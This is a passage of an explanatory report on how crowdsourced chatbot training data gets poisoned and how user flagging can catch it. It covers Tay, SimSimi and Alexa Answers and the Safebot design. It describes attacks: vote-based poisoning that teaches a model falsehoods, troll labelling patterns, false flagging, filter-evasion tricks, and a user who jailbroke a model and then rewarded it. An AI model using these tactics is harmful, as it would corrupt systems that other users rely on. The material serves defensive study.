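# Community-based detection of malicious contributions to crowdsourced training data

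## How people teach an AI system together, and how one of them can spoil it

Some AI systems keep learning from their users after release. A chatbot may store answers that users type in, and a developer may retrain a language model on which of its replies people liked. A contribution is anything a user supplies that the system learns from, whether a reply, a label or a vote. Learning from users costs little and brings in knowledge that developers would not have thought to write down. It also lets a stranger change what everyone else receives, as happened to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down within a day of its release in 2016.

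Data poisoning means corrupting a model by placing harmful examples in the data it learns from. One defence is community-based detection, in which the operator lets ordinary users report bad output, finds the contribution that caused it, and uses the reports to block similar contributions later.

### Three ways of teaching

The simplest way to teach a system is to give it a reply to store. SimSimi, a chatbot from 2002, works this way. Its makers say that tens of millions of people taught it every word of its responses, and that anyone can teach the shared version. Webwise, an Irish internet-safety service, explains that when a user types a reply to a question, SimSimi may give that reply to other people who ask the same thing. The system adds a record to a list and searches the list when someone asks the next question.

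Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a workplace assistant that joins a team's channels on the messaging service Slack and remembers relevant information from them. Many assistants with a memory keep notes on past conversations. When a new request arrives, they find the notes closest to it in meaning and give them to the language model before it answers. *SMSR* (2026), a paper on protecting such memories, points out that when several users share one memory, one person's conversations can affect the responses that all later users get.

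Users can also teach by labelling examples. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies users who supply short texts and mark each one "safe" or "unsafe", so that a program can learn to tell the two apart. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,000 volunteers wrote, labelled and ranked messages for OpenAssistant, an open project to build a chatbot. The project published 161,443 messages with 461,292 quality ratings for anyone to train on. A program trained on labels applies what it has learned to sentences no user has labelled, so a wrong label can cause errors on other sentences too.

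Voting takes the least effort from users, who only press a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart. The developer then trains the model to produce more of what people approved of. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in this way. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a model on the heart reactions people gave the company's chatbot, and their paper, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), describes such feedback as occasionally adversarial. Feedback can quickly change the model that everyone uses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model into a training signal and can release an updated model every five hours.

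*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that a user can teach a model a falsehood by voting on its answers, without writing any of them. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and state either a true sentence or a false one depending on the result, then votes for the false sentence whenever it appears. After training on a few hundred such votes, the model repeated the falsehood in answer to different questions. In the main test, the poisoned votes made up a tenth of 2,000 training examples, a far larger share than one person would have among the votes on a popular chatbot.

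### One bad lesson

Suppose a town library runs a chatbot that stores replies from its visitors. A visitor called Karl asks it where he can park. The chatbot has no answer, so it asks him to supply one, and he types "Only idiots drive here." The chatbot stores the question, the reply and Karl's user name. Over the next month, forty people ask about parking, each in slightly different words. The chatbot matches all their questions to Karl's and replies with the insult, which took him ten seconds and no technical skill to add.

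If the library had instead trained a language model on its visitors' conversations, the insult would be one of thousands of examples that each shift the model's internal numbers a little, and it would not be stored in a single record. It might have no visible effect, or it might make answers about buses ruder too.

### What malicious contributors do

A malicious contributor, whom some researchers call a "troll", deliberately teaches the system offensive, false or self-serving content. Chkroun and Azaria, who built a teachable chatbot called Safebot (*A Safe Collaborative Chatbot for Smart Home Assistants*, 2021), expected such people to teach it rude and offensive replies, unrelated replies, and advertisements for their own businesses, products or political views. Most users will recognise an insult as abuse, but an irrelevant reply looks like a software fault, and an advertisement may pass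 for a recommendation.

Where users teach by labelling, the attack is to label wrongly. Ju and colleagues distinguish several habits:

- Some trolls swap the labels, marking safe text as unsafe and unsafe text as safe, usually for only part of what they submit.
- Some mark everything safe, or everything unsafe, whatever the text.
- The "gaslight troll" submits only unsafe text, worded so that a program will find it hard to recognise, and marks all of it safe.

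They also include a lazy user who labels partly at random. This user means no harm but damages the training data in the same way, and an operator may be unable to tell carelessness from malice by looking only at the labels. Votes can be abused in a similar way. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) documents a real conversation in which a user got a model to break its safety rules and then gave it positive feedback. Training on that feedback would reward the model for breaking the rules.

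In false flagging, a user attacks the defence itself by reporting good content as bad to have it removed or its author punished. Chkroun and Azaria warn that even a few people doing this could make a chatbot forget all it has learned. The harm can continue after the deletion, because a system that screens new lessons against flagged ones will also start to reject lessons from honest teachers. If someone falsely flags the library chatbot's reply "We open at ten", the chatbot may then reject the next visitor's attempt to teach it "From ten o'clock".

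### Why word lists and staff review fall short

A list of forbidden words, an obvious first defence, can miss most offensive messages. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019), paid workers wrote offensive messages, and only 18.2% contained a word from a list of common obscenities. When the workers had to get their messages past an automatic filter, the share fell to 2.6% in the first round and 1.2% in the third. They turned to negation, figures of speech such as "snakes hiding in the grass", and remarks that offend only a reader who knows something about the world.

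People adapt in the same way outside experiments. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and their co-authors (2026) collected about two million chat messages from four games on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children. Roblox's filter masks forbidden text with hash signs. The researchers read 12,612 messages by 94 users whose messages the filter had masked before. These users respelled words, swapped letters for digits, invented code words, and split messages over several lines. When the filter masked one user's attempt to get a child's phone number, the user sent "numbe" and, on the next line, "r". These players were talking to each other, not teaching a chatbot, but a person who wants to teach a chatbot something forbidden can use all of these tricks.

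Staff could read each contribution before the system learns from it, but Chkroun and Azaria call this tedious and unworkable. For any large service, the arithmetic supports them. A moderator who spends five seconds on each message gets through 5,760 in an eight-hour day. Roblox handles billions of messages a day, and a single billion would need about 174,000 moderators. A small service could afford the labour, but its staff may lack the knowledge. For example, a reviewer at a software company does not know when the library opens, but the library's users do, and there are many more of them than reviewers.

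### How the community catches a bad lesson

Community detection starts when a user sees a bad reply. In the library example, a woman asks about parking and gets Karl's insult. She flags it as bad, either with a button or in ordinary words such as "Don't say that!" The chatbot looks up the record of the reply, finds Karl's name, and deletes the reply. It may also recheck whatever else Karl has taught. It then adds the insult to a second list, of rejected lessons. When anyone teaches a new reply, the chatbot compares it with both lists and refuses it if the closest match is on the rejected one. Because the comparison is based on meaning, it should also stop "Only morons come by car", which shares hardly any words with the original. Safebot follows this sequence, and Chkroun and Azaria argue that it gets better at refusing bad lessons with each malicious user whom other users catch.

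The tracing step depends on how people taught the system. If the system stores replies in a list, its operator can trace each one to its author. A model trained on votes or labels keeps no record of who contributed what, because every contribution has changed the same set of numbers. The operator can delete a suspect vote from the data, but must then retrain the model to remove the vote's effect.

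Whatever the design, somebody has to see the bad output before anybody can flag it. Suppose that one in twenty of the people who get Karl's insult reports it. On average, twenty people will get it by the time the first flag arrives, and there is a 13% chance that none of the month's forty visitors will report it. If the operator waits for three flags to guard against false flagging, an average of sixty people will get it. Rates of voluntary feedback can be far lower than one in twenty. Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of the Meta chatbot's messages received a heart. A heart is praise, and people may be readier to complain, but with a rate this low an operator can't assume that users will react at all.

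Some projects have the community check contributions before the system learns from them. In Mozilla's Common Voice, a collection of recorded speech, a clip enters the dataset only after two other users have confirmed that the speaker read the sentence correctly. OpenAssistant automatically removed messages that several volunteers had marked as spam. Volunteers who agreed to check still have to hear or read bad contributions, but visitors who came with a question do not. Checking first causes delay and requires a constant supply of volunteers.

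### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a detection method works. Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad, and recall is the share of bad items that are flagged.

Suppose a chatbot has ten stored replies, four of them offensive. Users flag five replies, of which three are offensive and two are harmless. Precision is 3/5, or 60%. Recall is 3/4, or 75%, because users missed one offensive reply. It is easy to raise either number if the other is allowed to fall. If users flagged all ten replies, recall would be 100% and precision 40%. If they flagged only one reply and it was offensive, precision would be 100% and recall 25%.

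Which number matters more depends on what happens after the flag. Kaushik and Hasan used a language model to pick out unsafe conversations in their Roblox data, with a precision of 31% and a recall of 71%. Roughly two out of three conversations that the model picked were harmless. This did little damage, because people reread what the model had picked and the mistakes cost them only time. A chatbot that deleted every flagged reply at the same precision would throw away two good lessons for each bad one. (The researchers used only models that they could run on their own computers, so these figures do not mark the limit of what an AI filter can do.)

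### Judging the contribution or the contributor

Example-level detection judges each contribution on its own content. User-level detection takes into account the record of the person who made it.

Suppose one person taught all four offensive replies among the ten, plus one harmless one. Users flagged three of the offensive replies but missed "Ask Mrs Holt, she knows all about that", an insinuation that reads as innocent by itself. Example-level detection leaves that reply in place. A user-level rule removes all five of the person's lessons because three were flagged. If the two harmless replies that users wrongly flagged came from people with no other flags against them, the rule can keep those replies. Recall is then 100% and precision 80%.

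This works because one person wrote the offensive replies. If four different people had each taught the system one, there would have been no record to check, and a malicious contributor can create the same situation by opening new accounts. In practice, though, abuse often comes from a small number of users. Kaushik and Hasan found that a small group wrote most of the messages that the Roblox filter masked, and they recommend that the platform reserve its slower, more careful checks for people the filter has caught repeatedly. OpenAssistant gave its moderators a "Trollboard", which ranked contributors by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had received, and moderators could delete everything a user had written. In simulations, Ju and colleagues got their best results in most settings from methods that considered the user's record as well as the individual example.

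Judging people by their record also makes false flags more harmful. A false flag removes one good reply under an example-level rule, but under a user-level rule a few people acting together can use false flags to wipe out everything an honest contributor has taught.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

A researcher can't calculate recall without knowing how many bad items went unflagged, and much of the evidence on community detection doesn't include that number. A case report such as Tay's shows that users can corrupt a public system, but not how often they do. Records from working platforms contain many real cases of malice, but usually omit the ones nobody noticed. Kaushik and Hasan had to label 2,000 conversations by hand to estimate how much their own filter missed. Also, on most of these platforms, a flag hides a message from other people but does not correct what an AI system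 has learned.

In a simulation, the researcher plants the bad items and therefore knows every one, so both numbers can be calculated exactly. The weakness is that the researcher also decides how the attackers behave. Ju and colleagues used real sentences but invented the trolls' behaviour, and in their main comparisons trolls made up half of the users. Mathematical proofs give guarantees, but only under stated conditions, such as a limit on how many flaggers lie, and a proof cannot establish that a given platform meets those conditions. Poisoning experiments like that of Hillel and colleagues measure how much bad data it takes to change a model, but they usually involve no other users who might have noticed the bad data and objected.

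Experiments with live participants are the most direct evidence on whether people notice and report bad replies. Chkroun and Azaria ran one with 192 paid participants and invited them to act as malicious users if they wanted to. People who are rude to a chatbot for a few minutes because they were invited to be may be easier to catch than people with a grudge and plenty of time.

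## Case reports: chatbots and assistants corrupted by their users

Tay is the best known of several public systems that passed on offensive or false material their users had supplied. The others include SimSimi, a dating game called Boyfriend Maker, and Alexa Answers, through which Amazon's customers wrote replies for its voice assistant. Press reports on these systems show how the bad material got in, what other users could do about it, and how the operators reacted. They cannot show how often attacks fail or how much harm flagging has prevented, because these systems made the news when something bad got through, and nobody writes an article when users flag bad material early and the operator deletes it.

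### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a young American woman. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). Within hours it was posting racist and sexist remarks. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it replied "It was made up". Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

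Microsoft had set up some defences before the release. Journalists noticed that Tay gave safe, stock answers about certain sensitive subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police. Readers could report offensive tweets to Twitter, but their reports did nothing to change Tay. Meta later gave its chatbot BlenderBot 3 a thumbs-down button that helped change the chatbot. Tay posted about 100 tweets a minute, so nine people could have read them all before they went out, at five seconds per tweet. Microsoft was large enough to afford this for a trial.

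Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, a corporate vice president of Microsoft Research, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" that exploited a vulnerability, and wrote that the company had prepared for many other types of abuse. He did not explain the vulnerability, as The Hacker News pointed out in *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016).

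The evidence does not establish that Twitter users taught Tay to be racist, though many accounts treat this as settled. The Daily Herald article *Amazon starts crowdsourcing Alexa responses. What could possibly go wrong?* states that users needed only a few hours to "train" Tay. But people produced many of the offensive tweets by asking Tay to repeat what they had written, which does not necessarily mean that it learned anything. Microsoft's first explanation, as eWeek printed it in *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, was that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which fits repetition at least as well as learning.

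Some remarks, including the one about the Holocaust, were not repetitions of this kind. eWeek's reporter concluded that Tay began by parroting people and later generated offensive remarks of its own. Outsiders cannot tell whether those remarks came from conversations earlier that day or from text that Microsoft had used to build Tay.

Microsoft could have fixed Tay by switching off the repeating if Tay only repeated what people said, but if Tay learned from them, someone would have had to find the conversations responsible and remove their effect. Tay is therefore weaker evidence of poisoned learning than its fame suggests, although it is good evidence that people will organise within hours to make a public chatbot offensive.

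Microsoft deleted the offensive tweets and never permanently restored Tay. On 30 March, it accidentally put the chatbot back online during testing. Tay posted about smoking drugs, then got stuck repeating one sentence several times a second, and Microsoft took it offline again.

### SimSimi and Boyfriend Maker

SimSimi clearly learned from its users, because they type the replies and the app stores them. Thailand banned it in 2012 after users had taught it to swear and to criticise leading politicians. Most people would call the swearing abuse, but the political replies are harder for community flagging to handle. Users may enjoy a joke about a minister and never report it, even if the government considers it the worst reply in the system.

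In April 2018 the app, which was popular with children in Brazil, went out of service there after accusations that it had sent sexual language, bullying and death threats. The developer called the suspension inevitable because, "at least in the last few days", the app had had a significant negative effect on Brazilian society. Any reports users had made by then had not removed enough of the bad replies to prevent the outcry. The developer could delete a reply once somebody found it, but users had taught SimSimi an enormous number of them. In both episodes, a whole country lost the service.

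Bad replies can also spread from one product to another. Boyfriend Maker, a phone game from 2012, let players chat with a virtual boyfriend, and its chat engine could reuse words learned from one player in conversations with others. Apple removed the game, which was rated 4+, from its store in November 2012 after reports that its replies referred to violent sexual acts and paedophilia. Journalists suspected that the replies came from SimSimi's engine, which the developer had used. But the engine may also have drawn on song lyrics, film dialogue and records of other people's chats, so the public evidence does not show which lines came from malicious players. In April 2013 Apple accepted a tamer version called Boyfriend Plus.

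### Alexa Answers: writing, voting and flagging

Alexa Answers had far more elaborate community checks than the other systems. In 2018 Alexa, the voice assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers, could not answer many questions, so Amazon first asked its own employees to write replies. In a month they added more than 100,000, which Alexa gave to customers millions of times, according to Amazon's *Alexa gets even smarter thanks to you*. In December 2018 the company invited some customers to join. Digital Trends reported that it chose them by their history of writing product reviews or by how much they used Alexa. In September 2019 Amazon let anyone with an Amazon account contribute.

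When enough people had asked a question that Alexa could not answer, the question appeared on a website. A contributor could type a reply of up to 300 characters. If the reply passed Amazon's filters, Alexa might read it to the next person who asked, after the words "According to an Amazon customer". Contributors earned points and badges but no money. VentureBeat, a technology news site, described three ways in which other people could then object:

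- After reading out a reply, Alexa asked "Did that answer your question?" A yes raised the reply's score and a no lowered it.
- Other contributors gave the reply between one and five stars on the website. Alexa stopped using replies whose combined score fell below a threshold.
- Contributors could flag a reply that broke the rules. A flagged reply disappeared from the website and from Alexa.

People who flagged a reply on Alexa Answers chose a reason from a menu that included "incorrect or irrelevant" and "spam", according to wikiHow's volunteer-written guide *Use Amazon's Alexa Answers Website*. If a person's replies attracted too many downvotes, Alexa would use fewer of them, as CIO reported in *Alexa Answers program goes public, allowing anyone to answer Alexa questions*.

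Bill Barton, the Amazon vice president in charge, expected these tools to catch "the noisy few, the bad few". In remarks that GeekWire reprinted, he added that Amazon would not withhold a good experience from 99 customers because one person "had something different in mind". That reasoning supports waiting for many complaints before removing a reply, although more people then hear the bad replies.

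Amazon did not tell The Columbian, a newspaper in Washington State, how many upvotes a reply needed before Alexa would use it. It also declined to explain to a Fortune reporter what its human editors did, according to *Amazon Is Crowdsourcing Alexa's Answers. Smart Tactic or a Questionable Move?* (Morris, 2019). Morris also reported that Amazon would use the replies to train the AI systems behind Alexa. Flagging a reply later would not undo that training.

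### Could listeners tell a bad answer from a good one?

Barton believed that votes from many users were a good enough sign of accuracy, according to infoDOCKET's *Citations not required Amazon will let anyone answer your Alexa questions now* (2019). But people usually ask a question because they do not know the answer. A listener who asks how many pressure points the human body has can tell that "my mom's cooking" is a joke, but has no way to judge a number. Contributors did not have to cite sources, so other contributors could not easily check a reply before voting for it.

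*Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens* (2021), a study that observed people using Alexa, gives some support to this worry. Participants accepted most of what the assistant told them, even when it was wrong. Only one was seen to question a source, asking "who is this other Amazon customer?" The study did not measure votes or flags, but people who believe a false answer will presumably say that it answered their question, which raises its score.

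Copying can also make one contributor's claim look like agreement among several. GearBrain, another technology site, asked what cork is made of and found four answers on the website. Alexa chose one that appeared twice in almost the same words. A listener who heard both versions on different days might take the second as confirmation of the first.

### What journalists found

In November 2019, a few weeks after the public launch, VentureBeat looked through the replies and tried them on Alexa devices. Alexa had told one user who asked whether AA batteries are safe to eat, "Yes, but don't eat too many." When asked which plants are bad for cats, it could answer "poison ivy and my moms cooking". Someone had answered a question about solving a Rubik's cube by recommending a Lego robot kit, and replies about zombies in Florida advertised a local fun run.

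One reply, a riddle about catching an elephant, ended with an obscene pun on the words "ash hole". It contained no forbidden word, so users had to catch the pun after Alexa had begun to read it out. But when Morris tried to mention the 1990s rock band Porno for Pyros, the filter rejected his harmless reply because of the word "Porno".

Not all the bad replies came from malicious contributors. Alexa's speech recognition garbled some questions before contributors saw them. One person who was asked how dolphins breed replied that they breathe with lungs, probably assuming that "breed" was a mistake for "breathe". Morris found the question "What is a piglet titus?", which was almost certainly about epiglottitis, a throat condition. Amazon's penalty for downvotes could therefore affect people who were trying to help.

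VentureBeat published about a dozen clearly bad replies. Amazon had already said that Alexa had shared hundreds of thousands of replies with customers, according to VentureBeat's *Alexa Answers is now generally available*. A dozen would be a tiny fraction of that number, but the journalists did not report how many replies they read, so nobody can calculate an error rate. They also did not know how many other bad replies users had already flagged, so the recall of the votes and flags is unknown.

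Amazon told VentureBeat that high-quality answers were important to it and that it would "continue to evolve Alexa Answers". A spokeswoman had given the Daily Herald the same sentence two months earlier. Some of the questions and replies that VentureBeat had sent to Amazon later disappeared from the service.

VentureBeat repeated the exercise in early 2020. By then, searching the website for "Holocaust", "Trump" or "suicide" returned nothing, which suggests that Amazon had blocked whole topics. Bad replies still appeared on other subjects. One contributor had written that "Hitler tied his shoes with little Nazis". Another said the rating of Google Home, a rival to Amazon's speaker, was "Poor". A third correctly said that Michael Bloomberg was running for president as a Democrat, then added that many people thought he was secretly working for the Republicans. A listener could recognise the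 first reply as a joke, but the other two sound factual.

### Rewriting a flagged answer

Amazon let contributors rewrite a flagged reply and submit it again. This is fair to honest contributors, who may only need to correct an outdated number, but malicious contributors can use it to find out what other users will tolerate. For example, if someone flagged "Yes, but don't eat too many" as a reply about batteries, its author could resubmit it as "Yes, small batteries pass through the body safely." The new version would be more dangerous because it no longer sounds like a joke, and a worried parent might believe it.

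Amazon had some protection against this. A spokeswoman told the Daily Herald that the company's filters picked out contributors who edited a reply many times. By 2022, according to the wikiHow guide, an edited reply that Alexa had been using went back into a queue until a moderator had checked it. Neither account mentions comparing each new lesson with those that users have already rejected, as Safebot does.

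Amazon kept the rule for Answer Groups, a related service in which customers with a shared interest answered one another's questions. Its *About Answer Groups* also lists penalties, which VentureBeat had been unable to find for Alexa Answers. They begin with warnings, followed by suspension and then a permanent block for people who keep breaking the rules. The checks before publication were stricter too, as an automatic system hid suspicious replies until the group's administrator approved them. In the service's *Community Guidelines*, Amazon told users to flag only content that was "legitimately inappropriate" and forbade them to post from several accounts or use ratings to lower another member's standing. Amazon evidently expected false flagging, but a rule against it can be enforced only if someone can recognise a false flag.

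Alexa Answers had another weakness in how it matched questions to replies. VentureBeat found that "What wine goes with chili?" and "What wine goes well with chili?" were separate entries with different answers. A malicious contributor could therefore enter the same falsehood under several wordings, and a user who flagged one copy would leave the others in place. The library chatbot described earlier would match both wordings to the same reply, so a bad reply would reach more people, but deleting it once would protect them all.

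### A false election answer, and the end of the service

The Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa has been claiming the 2020 election was stolen* (2023) describes a reporter asking Alexa about the 2020 US presidential election. Alexa said that Donald Trump had won Pennsylvania, which he had lost, and credited the claim to "an Alexa answers contributor". Amazon had said in 2019 that politics was off limits. Other false answers in the same test came from Rumble, a video site, and Substack, a newsletter service. The newspaper could not establish how long Alexa had been giving these answers, and it is not known whether the contributor was malicious or believed the claim.

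Amazon told the newspaper that Alexa had given the answers "a small number of times" and that the company had fixed them quickly once it knew. It said it moderated customers' replies with automatic tools, trained moderators and customer feedback. In this case, a journalist's complaint led to the correction. Alexa then stopped answering the questions the newspaper had sent to Amazon, but some other questions still produced claims of fraud. The company seems to have blocked particular questions without finding every answer that made the same claim.

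Alexa Answers no longer exists. Amazon announced that it would be unavailable after 14 May; the notice gave no year, but it was most likely 2025. The company said it had improved its AI systems and Alexa's knowledge in other ways, and did not mention abuse as a reason.

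## Safebot: a chatbot whose users remove its bad lessons

*Did I Say Something Wrong?* (Chkroun and Azaria, 2018) describes an early version of Safebot and a trial with four people. Chkroun and Azaria's 2021 paper gives the full design.

Safebot learns only what users deliberately teach it, so swearing at it in ordinary conversation does not teach it to swear. It has no built-in program for recognising offensive language. *A Reinforcement Learning-based Offensive semantics Censorship System for Chatbots* (2022) mistakenly says that Safebot uses a detection model to find malicious users, but in Chkroun and Azaria's design, other users find them.

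### Four datasets and three states

| Dataset | What it contains | Who fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Main responses | Sentences, the replies that users taught for them, the teacher and the date | Users, by teaching |
| Malicious | Replies that users marked as offensive, who taught them and who marked them | Users, by flagging |
| Criticism | Phrases that signal a bad reply, such as "That was not nice" | The researchers, in advance |
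| Language understanding | Things users may say when Safebot asks them a question, such as "cancel", and what each one means | The researchers, in advance |

The main and malicious sets start empty. To fill the criticism set, Chkroun and Azaria asked 50 people on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, how they would object to an offensive remark and to an irrelevant one. Of the 527 phrases collected, they kept the 441 that at least two of three judges accepted. Safebot recognises a complaint by its similarity to these phrases, so it may miss an unusual one, such as a sarcastic "Charming".

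Safebot is always in one of three states: interactive, when it chats; learning, when it takes a lesson; and investigation, when it questions a user who has complained.

### How Safebot compares sentences

To compare sentences by meaning, Safebot uses Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a list of 512 numbers. Researchers call such a list a vector, and one can picture it as an arrow. Sentences with similar meanings should produce arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine distance measures how much the directions of two arrows, u and v, differ:

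distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the arrows. If each sentence had only two numbers, the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) would each have length 5, and u · v would be 12 + 12 = 24. Their distance would be 1 − 24/25, or 0.04. Two arrows at right angles have a distance of 1.

In Chkroun and Azaria's examples, "Do you have hobbies?" has a distance of 0.1725 from "Are there any hobbies that you enjoy?" although the two share few words. Its distance from "Any plans for tonight?" is 0.668.

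When a user says something, Safebot finds the closest sentence in its main set. If the distance is no more than 0.3, it gives the reply stored with that sentence. Otherwise it says that it doesn't know what to say and asks for a lesson. The researchers tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. A low threshold makes Safebot ask for lessons too often, and a high one makes it give irrelevant replies. (One sentence in the 2021 paper has Safebot ask for a lesson when the distance is *below* the threshold, but the design only makes sense the other way round.)

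The encoder's similarity scores agree well, but not perfectly, with human judgments of sentence pairs. *Universal Sentence Encoder* (Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018) reports a correlation of 0.78 for the more accurate of two versions and 0.72 for the faster one, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

### One offensive reply, from lesson to removal

Suppose a user asks "Where are you from?" and Safebot has no close match. It asks for a lesson, and the user types "You should say none of your business." A text-matching rule removes "You should say" and keeps the rest. Safebot then checks the reply against the main and malicious sets. Because nobody has flagged anything yet, the malicious set is empty and cannot block the lesson, so Safebot stores it.

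A second user asks "Which country do you come from?" The closest stored sentence is "Where are you from?", so she gets the rude reply. She answers "Watch your language!" Her answer is closer to a phrase in the criticism set than to anything else, so Safebot enters the investigation state. It first asks her to confirm that it said something wrong, then asks whether the reply was very inappropriate or just unrelated.

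If the user says the reply was unrelated, Safebot deletes it and takes no action against the person who taught it. If the user says it was offensive, Safebot moves it to the malicious set and records a mark against the person who taught it. In either case, Safebot then invites the user to teach a better reply.

Later, a third user tries to teach "Mind your own business." Suppose the closest reply in the main set is at a distance of 0.6, and "None of your business" in the malicious set is at 0.2. The nearest neighbour is in the malicious set, so Safebot refuses the lesson and warns the user that the reply is "suspected as inappropriate and will not be learned". This check does not use the 0.3 threshold, so Safebot would also refuse the lesson if the distances were 0.6 and 0.55, even though the new reply resembled neither stored reply.

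### The pilot with four people

In 2018, Chkroun and Azaria gave four people different roles and had them use Safebot one after another. The first person taught an empty Safebot 15 harmless lessons, such as how to answer "How old are you?" The second person was asked to make Safebot as rude as possible and taught it 52 lessons, most of them offensive. One of the milder lessons was to answer "Where do you live?" with "I live in hell".

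The third person just chatted, knowing that she might see inappropriate comments. When she got several offensive replies, she objected with "Watch your language" and "Don't speak like that!", and Safebot moved those replies to the malicious set. She enjoyed the work and said, "It makes me feel good, like I have a mission". The fourth person taught Safebot many new replies and, as instructed, tried to include two offensive ones. Safebot rejected one and learned the other.

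The pilot showed that the whole sequence could work, from a bad lesson to the refusal of a later one. But it provides almost no evidence of how often the sequence works, because catching one lesson out of two is statistically compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 99%. Chkroun and Azaria also do not report whether Safebot wrongly refused any harmless lessons.

### Why the screen is weak while the malicious set is small

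An offensive lesson gets through whenever its nearest neighbour is in the main set, which is likely when the main set is much larger than the offensive one. In the 192-person experiment, users correctly marked nine replies as offensive, while the main set held 564 sentence–reply pairs after the first phase. If the sentence vectors carried no information about meaning, a new lesson would have had only about a 1.6% chance of landing nearest to one of the nine. The vectors do carry such information, but the difference in size still makes offensive lessons harder to catch.

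The main set also contains offensive replies that nobody has flagged yet. Safebot treats these as acceptable, which makes it more likely to accept similar lessons. The third pilot participant removed several of the rude replies, but dozens probably remained in the main set when the fourth participant arrived. Safebot would have accepted a new insult that resembled one of them.

More recent moderation systems use the same nearest-neighbour idea on a larger scale. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu that compares each post with a library of posts that moderators have already judged. The 16 nearest cases vote on the post's risk level. When the researchers enlarged the library from 1,000 cases to 40,000, a score that combines precision and recall rose from 64.0% to 83.8%.

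They also varied the balance between risk levels while keeping the library the same size. When the most common level had eight times as many cases as the rarest, recall for the worst-performing level fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. Safebot's imbalance was about 63 to one. Imbalance may affect Safebot differently, because it refuses a lesson on the basis of one very close match, whereas rare cases can be outnumbered in a vote of 16. Meta's *Class-RAG* (2024), an earlier system of this kind, had a nearly balanced library of 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe examples.

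A small set of bad examples can still be enough to detect close copies. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation*, describe how TikTok compares new videos with a few known bad ones, some of which moderators choose after reading user reports. On three harmful trends, the method found more than 95% of the videos, while TikTok's ordinary classifier found less than 3%. In tests on other trends, it needed only 5% to 10% of a trend's videos as examples, and adding more helped little. The method may work less well for a chatbot, because insults to its users vary much more than the videos in one trend.

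TikTok's system also avoids the problem of a large main set, because it compares new videos only with bad ones and acts when the similarity passes a fixed threshold. Safebot could do the same by refusing any lesson within, say, 0.3 of a malicious entry, even if a reply in the main set were closer. It would then catch more offensive lessons but also refuse more harmless ones. Lu and colleagues reduce this problem by giving each case its own threshold, which they set by checking how many bad posts and how many safe ones it catches. If a post is not close enough to any case, a person reviews it.

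A larger malicious set would not prevent every error, because an offensive sentence can be close in meaning to an inoffensive one. Lu and colleagues tested this on a public collection of unsafe requests and safe rewrites of them. They detected 65.8% of the unsafe requests when they made vectors directly from the text, as Safebot does, and 87.9% when another model first picked out the topic, the main claim and the suspicious phrases.

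### Four measures against false flagging

The 2018 version of Safebot protected honest teachers mainly by not treating a user as malicious until people had flagged at least three of that user's replies. The 2021 version has four protections.

Safebot keeps a counter for each reply and adds one whenever it uses the reply without getting a complaint. A complaint subtracts ten, and Safebot starts an investigation only when the counter reaches zero. Chkroun and Azaria reason that a reply many people have accepted is probably a good one.

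Suppose Safebot has used "We open at ten" 30 times without a complaint. The first complaint lowers the counter to 20, the second to 10 and the third to 0, which starts an investigation. If five satisfied users get the reply between one complaint and the next, the investigation starts after five complaints instead of three.

The counter also protects bad replies. Each complaint cancels ten quiet uses, so an established reply tends to gain points unless more than one user in eleven complains. Take the rude parking reply that Karl taught the library chatbot, and suppose again that one in twenty people who get it complains. The counter rises by 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 points per use on average. When a running total can rise by only one point at a time, the chance that it never falls back to zero equals its average gain. So if the counter starts at zero and users act independently, there is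 a 45% chance that Safebot will *never* investigate the insult, however many people receive it. (This is a calculation from the published rule, not a result that Chkroun and Azaria report.)

Under the second measure, only the first reply that each user marks as offensive goes into the malicious set. Safebot deletes up to ten more replies that the same user marks, but doesn't use them to screen new lessons. This stops one false flagger from filling the set with harmless sentences. It also slows the set's growth, because an honest user who flags many replies still adds only one entry. Under this rule, the third pilot participant would have left Safebot with only one rejected reply to compare new lessons with, and it might have missed both of the fourth participant's offensive lessons.

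Safebot also deletes everything a user has taught if other people repeatedly mark that user's replies. Chkroun and Azaria give two versions of this rule. The rule requires three marks in their description of the investigation state, but two replies marked by different users in their list of protective measures. Safebot does not add the deleted lessons to the malicious set, so any harmless ones do not affect how it screens later lessons.

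Finally, Safebot bans users from teaching it after they try to teach three different replies that it classifies as malicious. It still chats with them but stops asking for lessons. The ban limits how often a malicious user can reword an insult until it passes the screen. However, the screen may also refuse harmless lessons, so three wrong refusals would ban an honest user.

### How an attacker could exploit these rules

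Chkroun and Azaria do not report testing attacks on these measures, but the published rules suggest several.

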